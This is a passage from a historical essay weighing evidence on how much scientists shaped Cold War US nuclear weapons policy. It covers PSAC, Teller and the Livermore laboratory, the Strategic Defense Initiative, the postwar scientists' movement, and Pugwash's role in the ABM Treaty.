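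Credit for the satellites is harder to assign. Engineers had been studying reconnaissance from orbit since the 1940s, and Eisenhower did not approve CORONA until 1958. By then Killian was working in the White House and Land was still advising on intelligence. The advisers had a large part in that decision, but the 1955 report does not fully explain it.

### How Sputnik made room for PSAC

The panel's success did not give scientists a permanent place near the president. As late as 1957, when asked about appointing a science adviser, Eisenhower said he had not thought about any proposal to put a scientist in a policy position in the White House. *The Rise and Fall of the Science Advisor to the President* (Pielke and Klein, 2009) quotes his reply, along with notes of a 1950 conversation in which Killian and the physicist Lee DuBridge agreed that planning a wartime-style science organisation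 in advance had little value. They thought one would form around the leading scientists almost automatically when a crisis came.

Scientists' influence did more or less depend on a president who wanted advice. Rabi had been friends with Eisenhower since the late 1940s, when Eisenhower was president of Columbia University and Rabi taught physics there. Early in 1957 Rabi went to the White House to protest against cuts in basic research. According to Rigden, he got a sympathetic hearing but nothing more. On 15 October he returned as chairman of the advisory committee and proposed a presidential science adviser. Killian suggested a committee to support the adviser, and Eisenhower agreed to both. The difference seems to have been Sputnik, which the Soviet Union had launched eleven days before the second meeting.

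Eisenhower needed scientists partly for show. The public had lost confidence in American technology, the armed services were fighting over missile programmes, and a White House science adviser was visible evidence of action. Pielke and Klein make this point without denying that the access was real. Eisenhower promised Killian wide latitude and information from every corner of the government. (Killian, the first presidential science adviser, was not a scientist. He had trained in management and administration.)

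PSAC's use of this access is easier to judge where Eisenhower's earlier opinions are on record. Wang (2015), in *Sputnik Moments*, recounts that Eisenhower first wanted to put the space programme in the Defense Department and resisted calls for moon probes, arguing that America had no enemy on the moon. Killian and PSAC persuaded him that military control would restrict research and hamper cooperation with other countries, and he proposed a civilian agency instead. PSAC therefore influenced the terms of a major decision. Its role in the reorganisation of the Pentagon that same year was closer to ratification, because Eisenhower already wanted to curb the rivalry between the services and PSAC's support helped him do so.

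Eisenhower listened carefully to scientists, but he also rejected some of their advice. A month after Sputnik, a panel working under the old advisory committee warned in the Gaither Report that the Soviet Union could devastate the United States, and it called for fallout shelters on an enormous scale. Eisenhower was right to reject this advice. He knew that the intelligence behind the report was flawed, and he played down the threat.

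### Why Nixon abolished it

PSAC met for two days a month, with about a dozen specialised panels working under it. *Advice and Dissent*, by Primack and von Hippel, describes its purpose as providing independent advice that could check the "sometimes self-serving recommendations" that government agencies sent to the White House. This made PSAC useful to a president who distrusted the agencies, but a nuisance to anyone who had already sided with them.

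The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) was also easy to overlook. In a letter of December 1969, Garwin wrote that its Vietnam panel had just heard from Chester Cooper, who had worked on the war as a member of Bundy's White House staff. Cooper had not known at the time that the committee existed, although three of its panels were deeply involved in the war. This suggests that the committee's influence also depended on the president's staff knowing whom to ask, a condition missing from Bundy's dictum about what a president requires.

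Under Nixon, scientists' influence depended a great deal on the subject. The White House wanted advice on chemical and biological weapons, and Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, directly requested a panel on them from the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) and received its report. Nixon then surprised the panel by renouncing biological weapons altogether, including research on offensive uses. He extended the ban to toxins after panel members asked how he meant to treat them. Richard Garwin, a PSAC member, does not claim much credit for the committee here, and says its technical findings were a small part of what was going on.

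The Nixon administration did not want advice on missile defence. Every year the army had a system ready to deploy, and the Strategic Military Panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) told the president in a top-secret memorandum how an enemy could defeat it with countermeasures, tactics or sheer numbers. Kissinger wrote on one memorandum from an aide, "We must get PSAC out of strategy."

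The quarrel then became public. PSAC members asked DuBridge, then Nixon's science adviser, whether they should resign before giving Congress their personal views on missile defence. DuBridge asked Nixon and reported that they should stay, because Congress ought to hear those views. Other White House staff were less comfortable with this, and Garwin's testimony on the supersonic airliner added to their unease. Garwin thinks the conflict over missile defence probably contributed to the committee's abolition early in 1973.

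Other accounts emphasise different causes. Physics Today's *What it takes to be a presidential science adviser* identifies the trigger as the resignation of DuBridge's successor, Edward David, who left in frustration because Nixon would not listen to him. Guyford Stever, who ran the National Science Foundation and inherited some of the adviser's duties, recalled in *In War and Peace* (2002) that the White House was determined to get rid of its entire science apparatus. These explanations are compatible, since the disputes that annoyed Nixon's staff would also have made David's job impossible. Wang's *In Sputnik's Shadow* describes PSAC's members as technological sceptics, as ready to tell a president what technology could not do as what it could. Eisenhower had much more reason to value that scepticism than Nixon's staff did, because he was trying to hold down military spending while they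 were trying to win support for a missile defence system and an airliner.

Pielke and Klein think Nixon was only part of the problem. They interviewed seven science advisers to presidents from Lyndon Johnson to George W. Bush, reviewed the history of the post, and concluded that it was highly influential only briefly, immediately after Sputnik. Donald Hornig, who advised Johnson, could not recall the president ever asking him to settle a scientific question. Jimmy Carter accepted his science adviser's judgement that the country could not get 20 per cent of its energy from renewable sources by 2000, but then adopted that target for political reasons.

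Their explanation is mainly institutional. About 350 scientists advised the federal government in 1950, many of them friends from wartime projects. By 2003 there were some 8,000, on about 400 committees. As expertise spread through the agencies, the president had less need of one wise man, and the adviser became chiefly a coordinator of research budgets. After Congress re-established the office in 1976, the adviser had to testify before Congress, which gave presidents a reason to keep the post outside their inner circle.

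This evidence supports Panofsky's account of eroding influence better than Herken's account of alternating influence, though it has gaps. None of the seven had been science adviser to Eisenhower or Kennedy, so the interviews contain no direct testimony about the years when scientists supposedly had influence. Pielke and Klein themselves doubt that these years were a golden age, and point out that in 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, controlled much of what Eisenhower heard from scientists. They also measured the standing of only one White House office, and scientists may have gained in the agencies some of the influence they lost in the White House.

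Even Nixon's science adviser, David, won an occasional argument. He told Pielke and Klein that political staff wanted to cancel the last two moon landings because an accident might hurt Nixon's chances in the 1972 election. David argued that the nation had already paid for everything except the fuel, and suggested moving Apollo 17 from just before the election to December. Both missions flew. This is David's own account, but if it is right, he changed the outcome under a president who is supposed to have stopped listening to scientific advice.

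### Did presidents choose advisers who agreed with them?

The most serious objection to Herken's view is that presidents may have listened to scientists whose conclusions they already liked. Eisenhower appointed Killian, a leader of the moderate scientists, instead of someone like Teller, who had called Sputnik a worse defeat than Pearl Harbor. According to Wang, Eisenhower knew that the moderates were more sympathetic to arms control, including a nuclear test ban. Because scientists were divided among the three schools Gilpin described, a president could settle much of the advice in advance by choosing whom to appoint. In that case, listening to his advisers would mean approving views he had already selected.

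The dissertation *Containing science* describes the government doing this on a larger scale. When scientists who favoured disarmament raised technical objections to nuclear weapons, officials promoted the equally technical arguments of scientists who supported the weapons. Some officials preferred to have no advisers at all. Herken relates that Ronald Reagan's budget director wanted to gut the White House science staff in 1981 because "we know what we want to do, and they'll only give us contrary advice".

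The events of 1941 are hard to reconcile with this objection. Bush had little enthusiasm for an atomic bomb when Roosevelt put him in charge of research. The British results changed his mind, and he then brought Roosevelt a conclusion that neither of them had held two years before.

The evidence from the Killian panel is more mixed. Eisenhower had already based American strategy on nuclear weapons and smaller conventional forces, so he was inclined to accept the panel's advice to speed up missile development. But he could not have chosen Land for favouring the U-2, because Land learned of the design only after the study had begun.

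Presidents also changed their minds after making their appointments. Eisenhower, a fiscal conservative, doubted that the government should pay for basic research on a large scale. In 1960 he told PSAC's scientists that they had convinced him it was "a federal responsibility". Eisenhower also influenced his advisers. George Kistiakowsky, the chemist who succeeded Killian, wrote that he had arrived thinking of himself as a technician who would carry out his superiors' policies, and that talking with Eisenhower had made him think about what the policies were for. Herbert York and Jerome Wiesner, who became Kennedy's science adviser, also acknowledged Eisenhower's effect on their thinking. The agreement between Eisenhower and his advisers by 1960 therefore doesn't prove that he chose them because they already shared his views.

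The reply is strongest where scientists told officials about something they did not know they could have. Roosevelt could accept the atomic bomb, and Eisenhower a spy plane, without giving up anything they already wanted. Advice to hold back was harder for a president to accept. Bush gave such advice in 1944 without success, and PSAC's annual warnings about missile defence prompted Kissinger's note.

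## The view that scientists mostly drove the arms race

Officials were reluctant to accept advice to hold back. Several insiders concluded from this that scientists had a great deal of influence on nuclear weapons policy, most of it toward producing more weapons.

### Weapons that began in the laboratory

Solly Zuckerman, an anatomist by training, advised British defence ministers and prime ministers on science from 1960 to 1971. In a 1980 lecture to the American Philosophical Society and in his 1982 book *Nuclear Illusion and Reality*, he argued from experience that people in the weapons laboratories first proposed new or improved warheads, and the military chiefs then passed these proposals on to ministers as requirements. Most people, he argued, wrongly assumed that generals identified a need and asked scientists to meet it. He did not accuse the technicians of wanting a war, since he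 saw them as doing their jobs.

After NATO armies in Europe acquired battlefield nuclear weapons, Zuckerman used war games to study what would happen if they fired them. He told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that such a battle would devastate the whole region and then either stop or escalate. He added that nobody who decided to introduce nuclear artillery shells had ever seen one fired. That inexperience fits his thesis, but soldiers can ask for a weapon without understanding what it does.

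Herbert York reached a similar view in the United States. In *Race to Oblivion*, York (1970) argued that American decisions had set the pace of the arms race, often before any Soviet action required them. He blamed technologists who used the fright over Sputnik to sell weapons by describing a threat and then offering the device to meet it. York and Jerome Wiesner had already written that the dilemma of growing military power and shrinking security "has no technical solution", a judgement the ecologist Garrett Hardin quoted in *The tragedy of the commons* (1968).

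Zuckerman and York wrote mainly from experience. Matthew Evangelista compared the two superpowers more systematically in *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988). He found that new American weapons came "from the bottom". Researchers or officers proposed them, gathered support, and waited for a crisis that would persuade senior leaders to approve them. In the more centralised Soviet system, the leadership ordered new weapons "from the top", usually in response to something the Americans had done.

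Battlefield nuclear weapons were one of his cases. Evangelista (1989), in *Issue-area and foreign policy revisited*, points out that the syllabus of a 1947–48 army staff course on trends in warfare did not indicate that atomic weapons might support ground troops. By early 1951 Oppenheimer and General James Gavin were writing about such uses in journals. In February 1952 a government study called Project Vista reported on the tactical defence of Western Europe, and that spring the United States secretly deployed some of the new systems in Britain and the Mediterranean. Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb, so pressure for new weapons did not come only from Teller and his friends.

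Evangelista's "bottom" included army officers and company engineers as well as government scientists. His comparison is therefore good evidence that American weapons usually originated well below the president, but weaker evidence that scientists were responsible for them. It also suggests that scientists' influence depended on their political system. Soviet physicists could also design a hydrogen bomb, but they had fewer ways to promote a weapon their leaders had not asked for.

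In *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994), published by the Federation of American Scientists, the federation's president, Jeremy Stone, blamed Edward Teller in particular, writing that no scientist had ever had more influence on the risks humanity has run. His case rests largely on Teller's lobbying for the Super, but he also gave a general reason why scientists' influence might favour weapons. He argued that scientists can keep a weapon from being invented only if nearly all of them hold back, while a single determined advocate can bypass his colleagues and appeal to politicians. Stone's example of successful restraint was Werner Heisenberg's circle in wartime Germany, though many historians doubt that Heisenberg was deliberately stalling. Stone's reasoning does not depend on that example, however, and Teller twice more bypassed sceptical colleagues to promote a proposal.

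### The second weapons laboratory

By 1951 Teller was convinced that Los Alamos was working too slowly on the hydrogen bomb, and he wanted a second laboratory to compete with it. In December he put the idea to Oppenheimer and the General Advisory Committee, who turned him down. The traditional story is that he then recruited the air force and forced the Atomic Energy Commission to give way. Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, calls this account "partisan, highly colored, and incomplete", though not exactly wrong. Hacker was the laboratory's historian, but he worked from administrative records of the time, which show how much Ernest Lawrence contributed.

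In early 1950 the commission had approved a prototype of a giant accelerator that Lawrence wanted to build to make tritium and plutonium for weapons. It was too big for his laboratory at Berkeley, so the project took over an empty naval air station at Livermore, forty miles away. York and other young Berkeley physicists used the same site to prepare an experiment that measured the temperature of burning thermonuclear fuel in a nuclear test in May 1951. The accelerator failed, and the commission ended the programme in August 1952. But by then the commission owned a convenient site, and the physicists had shown that they could do weapons work.

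Thomas Murray, one of the five commissioners, approached Lawrence in the same month that the GAC rejected Teller's idea. According to Physics and History's *The Second Weapons Lab* (2020), the committee's negative attitude had disappointed Murray. Lawrence sent York around the country to canvass opinion and showed Teller the site in February. Teller was also lobbying Congress and the Defense Department, and David Griggs, the air force's chief scientist, had invited him to join its science board. Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998) reports that the commission's resistance first weakened in late 1951, when the air force came out in favour. The new laboratory opened in September 1952.

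Scientists clearly influenced the decision to create a second laboratory. The commission and its advisers were on record against it, and it is hard to see what besides the campaign for it would have changed their minds within a few months. Teller's share of the credit is less clear. The air force's pressure made the proposal difficult to refuse, and Lawrence made it easier to accept by offering an existing site and a group of able young physicists. Oppenheimer and the commission's chairman, Gordon Dean, both later testified that the site and the physicists had helped to win them over. Teller recalled that Lawrence had encouraged him to argue for the laboratory and promised him full support.

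Lawrence also had more say over the terms. Teller wanted something much more ambitious, but York, who ran the new laboratory, followed Lawrence's preference for starting small. The laboratory opened with 123 people and a projected budget of $600,000, and its main job was to help Los Alamos with measurements and tests. Teller probably affected when the commission approved the laboratory, and perhaps whether it did, but what it approved was closer to Lawrence's plan.

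### Military customers

Livermore's first bombs, tested in Nevada in 1953 and at Bikini in 1954, performed so badly that some observers mocked them as "fizzles". Even so, by 1954 the laboratory had well over a thousand staff and a budget of $14 million. Zuckerman could have cited Livermore as an example of a laboratory that grew before any of the armed services had much use for its work.

But Livermore remained a marginal weapons designer until it found customers, and rivalry between the armed services helped it find them. Los Alamos was busy with large hydrogen bombs for the air force, which left an opening for a younger rival that could make small warheads. The army wanted nuclear artillery shells. In June 1957 the navy gave Livermore the job of designing the warhead for Polaris, its new submarine-launched missile, and by the end of the 1960s most of the warheads in the American strategic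 stockpile were Livermore designs.

Project Pluto shows that a laboratory could do little without a military customer. Livermore spent years developing a nuclear-powered ramjet engine for an unmanned aircraft, and a prototype passed its first tests in 1964. The Defense Department cancelled the project a week later because it had no need for the engine.

A 1982 memorandum in the Reagan Library's *Folder 48 (08/10/1982-08/20/1982)* (2025) gives a more mixed picture of who set the weapons laboratories' agenda. Sydell Gold, of the National Security Council staff, explained that the government gave the laboratories a general level of funding and let them choose their own research priorities, as Zuckerman would have expected. But she also complained that they "invariably" put their resources into the weapons the government currently wanted, at the expense of long-range ideas.

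Two detailed histories of missile technology support the case for military demand. In *Making the MIRV* (1975), the political scientist Ted Greenwood studied how the United States came to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. Engineers in several organisations had the idea at about the same time, so no single inventor was essential. The idea succeeded because it suited several powerful groups. The air force wanted to hit more targets, the navy wanted to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, could offer both more warheads without buying more missiles.

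Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist of science, asked in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) why missiles became so precise. He rejected the idea that guidance technology improves by its own momentum. Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at MIT pursued accuracy energetically, but it needed customers who wanted accuracy enough to pay for it. The air force did, because it hoped to destroy Soviet missiles and other small military targets. The navy at first accepted much less accuracy, since Polaris was meant mainly to threaten cities. Makers of airliner guidance systems put more effort into reliability and cost than into accuracy.

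Greenwood and MacKenzie both give engineers a large role, so their work does not support the older view that scientists simply filled generals' orders. But they show that a good idea and an eager inventor were not enough. Wolfgang Panofsky went further in *Science, technology and the arms race* (1981), attributing the continuing build-up mainly to the superpowers' use of nuclear weapons as political tools. If he was right, laboratories affected which weapons governments bought more than whether they kept buying them.

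### The X-ray laser and Reagan's speech

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The government called it the Strategic Defense Initiative, and critics called it Star Wars. Teller had been promoting an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, which seemed to fit the president's purpose. In theory the laser could turn some of the bomb's energy into a beam and destroy a missile thousands of miles away. Livermore had tested the principle underground in Nevada in November 1980. The Los Angeles Times (1985) quoted a scientist who watched the speech at the White House and remembered that most of his colleagues were stunned, while Teller was "just beaming".

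Many people concluded that Teller had sold the idea to Reagan. The former secretary of state George Shultz traced a longer history in his memoirs, in a passage published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation. It includes five important occasions before the speech:

- In 1967 Reagan, newly elected governor of California, visited Livermore and heard about Teller's research on using nuclear explosives to stop missiles. He asked many questions but gave no opinion.
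- In July 1979 he toured the air defence command in Colorado. A general told him that it could track a Soviet missile but could not stop it, and Reagan replied that there must be something better.
- In September 1981 a small White House group began to discuss missile defence. At various times it included Teller, the retired general Daniel Graham, several businessmen and George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser.
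- In December 1982 Reagan asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, whether a defence was feasible.
- On 11 February 1983 the chiefs gave him an encouraging report.

Teller saw the president privately between the third and fourth of these. On 23 July 1982 he wrote to ask for at least $55 million more for Livermore's work, warning that the Soviet Union might be a few years ahead. Keyworth recommended a meeting. He called Teller his "close friend and mentor", admitted he was not entirely objective, and pointed out that Teller might be offended if Reagan did not ask for his advice. Gold told her superiors that scientists did not yet know enough to justify an all-out effort on the laser. Reagan met Teller for half an hour on 14 September and wrote in his diary, published by the Reagan Foundation, that Teller was "pushing an exciting idea".

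The diary also contains the best evidence against giving Teller most of the credit. In his *Diary Entry* for 11 February, Reagan wrote that "a super idea" had come out of lunch with the Joint Chiefs. The idea was to tell the world that America wanted to protect its people, not avenge them. He intended to ask scientists to volunteer to bring this about.

The officers and White House staff had their own reasons for supporting a defence. Admiral James Watkins, who led the chiefs' presentation, lamented the endless arms race, according to a former White House official's account in SpaceNews. Robert McFarlane, the deputy national security adviser, worried that the administration had found no acceptable way to base its new MX missile. He told Shultz that he saw the programme partly as a way to get Soviet attention in arms talks.

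Ordinary scientific advice had little effect on the announcement. Keyworth had asked a panel of the White House Science Council to assess the possibilities, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars* describes the panel's recommendations as lukewarm. TIME's *How Reagan Became a Believer* reports that the White House bypassed the usual review by other departments, and that the secretaries of defence and state were fully informed only in mid-March. TIME's *Reagan for the Defense* records that Hans Bethe, one of the experts invited to the White House for the speech, told reporters he did not think the proposed defence could be built.

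Historians and participants still disagree about how to divide the credit for the Strategic Defense Initiative. Evangelista attributed it mainly to physicists and weapons designers at Livermore, and noted that missile defence funding was already growing quickly by March 1982. The journalist William Broad, quoted at length by Stone, emphasised two years of lobbying in which Teller wrote repeatedly to the president and drafted a speech for him. Teller told government investigators that he "did not do much, very little". Shultz insisted that the vision was Reagan's own. The historian Peter Westwick (2008) took a middle position in *Remembering Reagan and SDI*, concluding that by 1980 Reagan had heard about missile defence, including Teller's ideas, from various sources, but that Teller was frustrated by his lack of personal access to Reagan until September 1982.

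Westwick's version fits the documents best. Broad's evidence shows how hard Teller worked, but not that Reagan would have acted differently without Teller's efforts. Reagan had wanted an alternative to deterrence since at least 1979, the 1980 Republican platform called for missile defence research, and a presidential directive of 1981 ordered it, as the Nuclear Museum notes. Teller may have made Reagan more confident that a defence was possible. That would be influence, but nobody has shown that it determined the decision or its timing.

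### Pushing where officials already lean

Teller's influence is easier to judge after the speech, because he and Reagan then wanted different things. Teller wanted the X-ray laser to have a leading place in the programme, while Reagan disliked the idea of a defence that relied on nuclear explosions. In his *Memorandum From the Science Advisor to the President* of 11 June 1985, Keyworth told the White House chief of staff that they had deliberately kept the laser "out of SDI's limelight", partly because it was nuclear and partly because it could be used to attack first. The Energy Department continued to fund the research, and Keyworth thought it should pay for more tests. But Teller had not persuaded Reagan to put a nuclear device at the centre of the programme, even though his close friend Keyworth was science adviser and he had two more meetings with the president on the day of the memorandum.

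An adviser who recommends what officials already want will appear to win most arguments. Suppose a government is considering ten new weapons and would approve eight of them without any scientific advice. An enthusiast who recommends all ten will see eight approved, but will have changed nothing. A sceptic who opposes all ten and persuades the government to drop one of the eight will look like a failure because seven are still approved, despite having changed one decision.

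Counting how often scientists got their way on nuclear weapons doesn't separate their influence from what officials already wanted. For much of the Cold War, presidents, Congress and the armed services tended to approve new weapons, so scientists who advocated them would have won more often than those who opposed them, even if both sides were equally persuasive. The creation of the Livermore laboratory is stronger evidence of scientists' influence than the Strategic Defense Initiative, because the responsible agency at first refused. But Teller and Lawrence were still arguing for something the air force favoured.

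One reply, suggested by York's argument, is that officials may have leaned towards new weapons partly because scientists had spent years describing Soviet threats and promising technical answers to them. Teller did both in his letter of July 1982. This kind of influence would be almost impossible to see in the records of a single decision, because officials would already hold the scientists' view when the discussion began. Shultz thought the 1967 briefing at Livermore might have given Reagan the first hint of his idea. That is possible, but Reagan made no comment at the time, and the visit to Colorado that plainly disturbed him came twelve years later.

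## The view that influence came through ideas, campaigns and contacts with Soviet scientists

York's argument implies that scientists promoted new weapons partly by changing what officials took for granted, years before any decision. Several historians have argued that other scientists promoted restraint in the same way.

### The scientists' movement of 1945–1946

Alice Kimball Smith's *A Peril and a Hope* (1965) is the standard history of the first campaign. Smith had lived at Los Alamos during the war and later helped edit the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, so she knew many of the campaigners. The campaign grew out of the same worries in the wartime laboratories that had produced the Franck Report. For two months after Hiroshima the scientists said little in public, because the War Department had asked them not to.

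The Manhattan Project scientists broke their silence after 3 October 1945, when the War Department released the May-Johnson bill. It would have let serving military officers run a new atomic energy agency and imposed long prison terms for breaches of secrecy. By the end of the month, according to Drueding's *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (2004), people from every major project laboratory had met in Washington and founded what became the Federation of American Scientists. Most were young, and only six of the 23 delegates at its Washington office that November were thirty-five or older. The government's wartime advisers stayed out of the movement, and Oppenheimer, Lawrence and Fermi had urged Congress to pass the bill quickly.

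By December the bill was essentially dead. Senator Brien McMahon, an ally of the scientists, sponsored a replacement that gave a civilian commission control of the bomb programme, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. The scientists did not get everything they wanted, because as fear of Soviet spying grew, Congress had added strict secrecy rules and a committee of officers to oversee the commission's military work. According to Drueding, opponents portrayed scientists who objected to these changes as potential spies.

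This is a good case of scientists influencing the terms of a law. The War Department wanted Congress to pass its bill within weeks, and the most eminent insiders supported it. The scientists who protested had help from Truman's budget officials, who disliked the bill because it would have made the new agency too independent of the president. The officials might have had the bill amended even if scientists in the laboratories had not protested. But the protest slowed the bill down, and without that delay it could have become law before the officials had won their argument.

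Civilian control probably affected the number of bombs less than the campaigners had hoped. According to The New York Review of Books, Bundy observed that Truman never turned down the civilian commission's recommendations to expand production.

### What Baruch did to the Acheson–Lilienthal plan

The campaigners cared even more about international control. In January 1946 Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, headed a committee to work out an American proposal. A board of consultants did most of the drafting under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority. Oppenheimer was the board's only physicist, and the proposal's main idea was largely his. He thought inspectors could never reliably catch a government diverting material from its own plants. The board therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every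 plant that could make bomb material. Governments could do only the safer work. If a government seized a plant, the others would know at once and have time to respond before it could build a bomb.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch thought a warning was not enough and insisted on punishment for violators, which no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape. He presented this version on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate proposed banning and destroying all atomic bombs first, which would have disarmed the United States before any system of control existed. The negotiations continued for years without result.

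Supporters of Baruch's plan had opposite hopes for it. According to The New York Review of Books' summary of Bundy's account, Baruch saw the bomb as a "winning weapon" and was among those who hoped the Soviet Union would refuse, while scientists supported the plan because they believed nothing less strict could remove the danger. Nobody in the government seriously considered a more modest deal, in which the Soviet Union could have built some bombs and both countries would have accepted limits.

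Oppenheimer clearly influenced what the United States proposed, and Baruch then made the change that gave the Soviet Union its easiest reason to refuse. But it is doubtful that Baruch wrecked an agreement the scientists had made possible, because Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and even the original plan would have opened Soviet mines to foreigners while the Americans kept their bombs for a transitional period.

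The movement's methods were also poorly suited to this goal. Drueding calls international control the aim the scientists most wanted and least understood how to pursue. They lectured, wrote and lobbied in the United States, but American public opinion had little effect on the Soviet government. By 1950, a shortage of money and accusations of communism had largely ended the movement. Scientists who wanted to change Soviet policy needed a way to reach people in Moscow.

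### How an idea might travel from a seminar to a treaty

The political scientist Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, attributed the practice of nuclear arms control largely to an American "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about how something works and what governments should do about it. Leaders can learn about ordinary war from experience, but nobody had experienced a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders had to rely on theories and models supplied by a small group of experts.

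The group's central idea was that enemies who meant to stay armed could still agree on limits that made war less likely. Most earlier campaigns had aimed for disarmament instead. Physicists worked on the idea of limits with strategists such as the economist Thomas Schelling, in seminars and summer studies around Harvard and MIT in the late 1950s and early 1960s. They argued that the danger depended less on how many weapons each side had than on whether either could gain by striking first, and that if both could always retaliate, neither would have a reason to start a war.

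Some members of the group joined the Kennedy administration or advised it, and officials began to use the idea when they planned forces and negotiations. Other members explained it to Soviet scientists, who could present it to their own leaders. In Adler's account, the two governments then wrote the idea into the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences so that each side could still retaliate.

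This account can explain why Nixon signed a treaty that matched what many PSAC members had been recommending for years, even though his White House tried to exclude the committee from strategy. If the idea had already spread through the government, the scientists could influence the decision without taking part in it. A study of one committee could miss that influence.

A treaty that matches a theory is weak evidence that the theory shaped it, however, because governments can sign the same text for several reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration sought disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union simultaneously in the negotiations. The political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long go further and argue that many American policymakers never accepted nuclear parity and kept seeking an advantage. To support Adler's view, a historian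 would need to show that officials relied on the experts' reasoning even when it went against something they wanted.

### Pugwash and what the Soviet files contain

American and Soviet scientists met mainly at the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. The conferences began in July 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, two years after Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell issued a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first meeting. Afterwards the organisation was usually short of money, and the American branch had an income of only $21,000 in 1964, according to the *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*.

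Pugwash participants were supposed to attend as individuals, but the Soviet government chose its delegates and hoped they would spread its propaganda, while some American delegates kept in close touch with the White House. Suspicious Americans called Pugwash a communist front. But because the Soviet government supervised its delegates closely, officials in Moscow also read reports of what Western scientists had said.

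In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista argues that Pugwash and similar groups sometimes played a crucial part in Soviet decisions. Their members brought information and ideas into a closed society and strengthened officials who preferred a moderate response to the United States. The book covers nuclear testing, including the 1963 test ban, missile defence, and conventional forces.

Evangelista's argument depends heavily on who the Soviet participants were. In *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994* (Spencer, 1994), an interview with the sociologist Metta Spencer, Pugwash's co-founder said that the Soviet Academy of Sciences was very powerful and had many scientists doing military work. Its vice-president led the first Soviet delegation. Such people could speak to ministers, and some could reach the top leaders. An American professor who persuaded one of them gained a kind of access to the Soviet government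 that no public campaign could provide.

In Moscow, Evangelista used the archives of the Academy, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. He said there was "not as much there as one might hope", according to Spencer's notes, published as *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (Spencer, 1994). He was more positive in his introduction to *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of newer research on Pugwash. There he singled out a September 1972 report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, as particularly valuable.

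Millionshchikov wrote that report four months after the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He was trying to justify continued government support for Pugwash, so he had a strong reason to claim credit for the treaty. The report is good evidence of what Soviet scientists thought their government valued, but much weaker evidence of why the government had acted.

*Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019) lists the privacy of the Pugwash conferences and the organisation's complicated structure among the obstacles to research. Participants spoke more freely because nobody would publish what they said, but this also left historians with less to work with.

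### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

An anti-ballistic missile, or ABM, is designed to destroy an incoming missile or warhead. The American scientists who opposed ABM defences argued that they would speed up the arms race, because an enemy could build enough extra warheads to overwhelm them, usually for less than the defences cost. They also argued that defences could make a crisis more dangerous. A defence that could not stop a full attack might still stop the weakened, disorganised retaliation of a country that had already been hit, which would give each side a reason to strike first.

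Soviet scientists did not accept the case against missile defence at once. Jack Ruina, an engineer, and Murray Gell-Mann, a physicist, presented it in January 1964 at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. Rani's case study *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, which tests Evangelista's argument step by step, reports that the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical that month but more sympathetic by the end of the year. He had met American scientists informally in between, and two Americans who saw him before and after thought these meetings had changed his mind. Their recollections are the best evidence of persuasion, though both were hardly neutral about whether American arguments had worked.

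In conversations with Soviet scientists that year, Americans also argued that ABM systems would be ineffective against a determined opponent, according to von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* (1989). A Soviet listener could accept this technical point without accepting that defences were dangerous.

But Soviet officials were hearing a similar proposal through diplomatic channels. Nazarkin (2021), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, quotes the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. On 16 January 1964 William Foster, the director of the American arms control agency, told Dobrynin over lunch that both countries could renounce a major ABM system, which Foster estimated would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. The proposal reached the Soviet government in the same month as the Udaipur conference, from an official who could act on it. Foster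 could not, however, spend days going over the technical details with a sceptical Soviet physicist, and Soviet leaders had more reason to suspect his motives.

The Soviet Union was already building a defence around Moscow, and its position changed slowly. The Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (2023), in *On Libya, Antimissile Defense, as Well as Other Autobiographical Events*, remembers an older man asking him sarcastically how anyone could forbid defence. But on 18 March 1966, Moscow told Dobrynin to find out whether the Americans would limit ABM systems as part of a package with offensive weapons. Foster was unenthusiastic. When President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, raised the matter at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, still opposed limits on defence.

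Historians who rely on the public record will therefore date the Soviet change of mind too late. The 1966 sounding came late enough that the conversations of 1964 could have influenced it. It also suggests an ordinary bargaining motive, because the Soviet Union was behind in offensive missiles and had much to gain from limiting them.

By then the Soviet scientists were disagreeing with their own military. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist spoke in favour of limiting ABM systems, and a military official in the same delegation spoke against it. Rani reports that the disagreement drew political leaders' attention. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of a smaller American-Soviet study group that had grown out of Pugwash.

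### The Senate vote of August 1969

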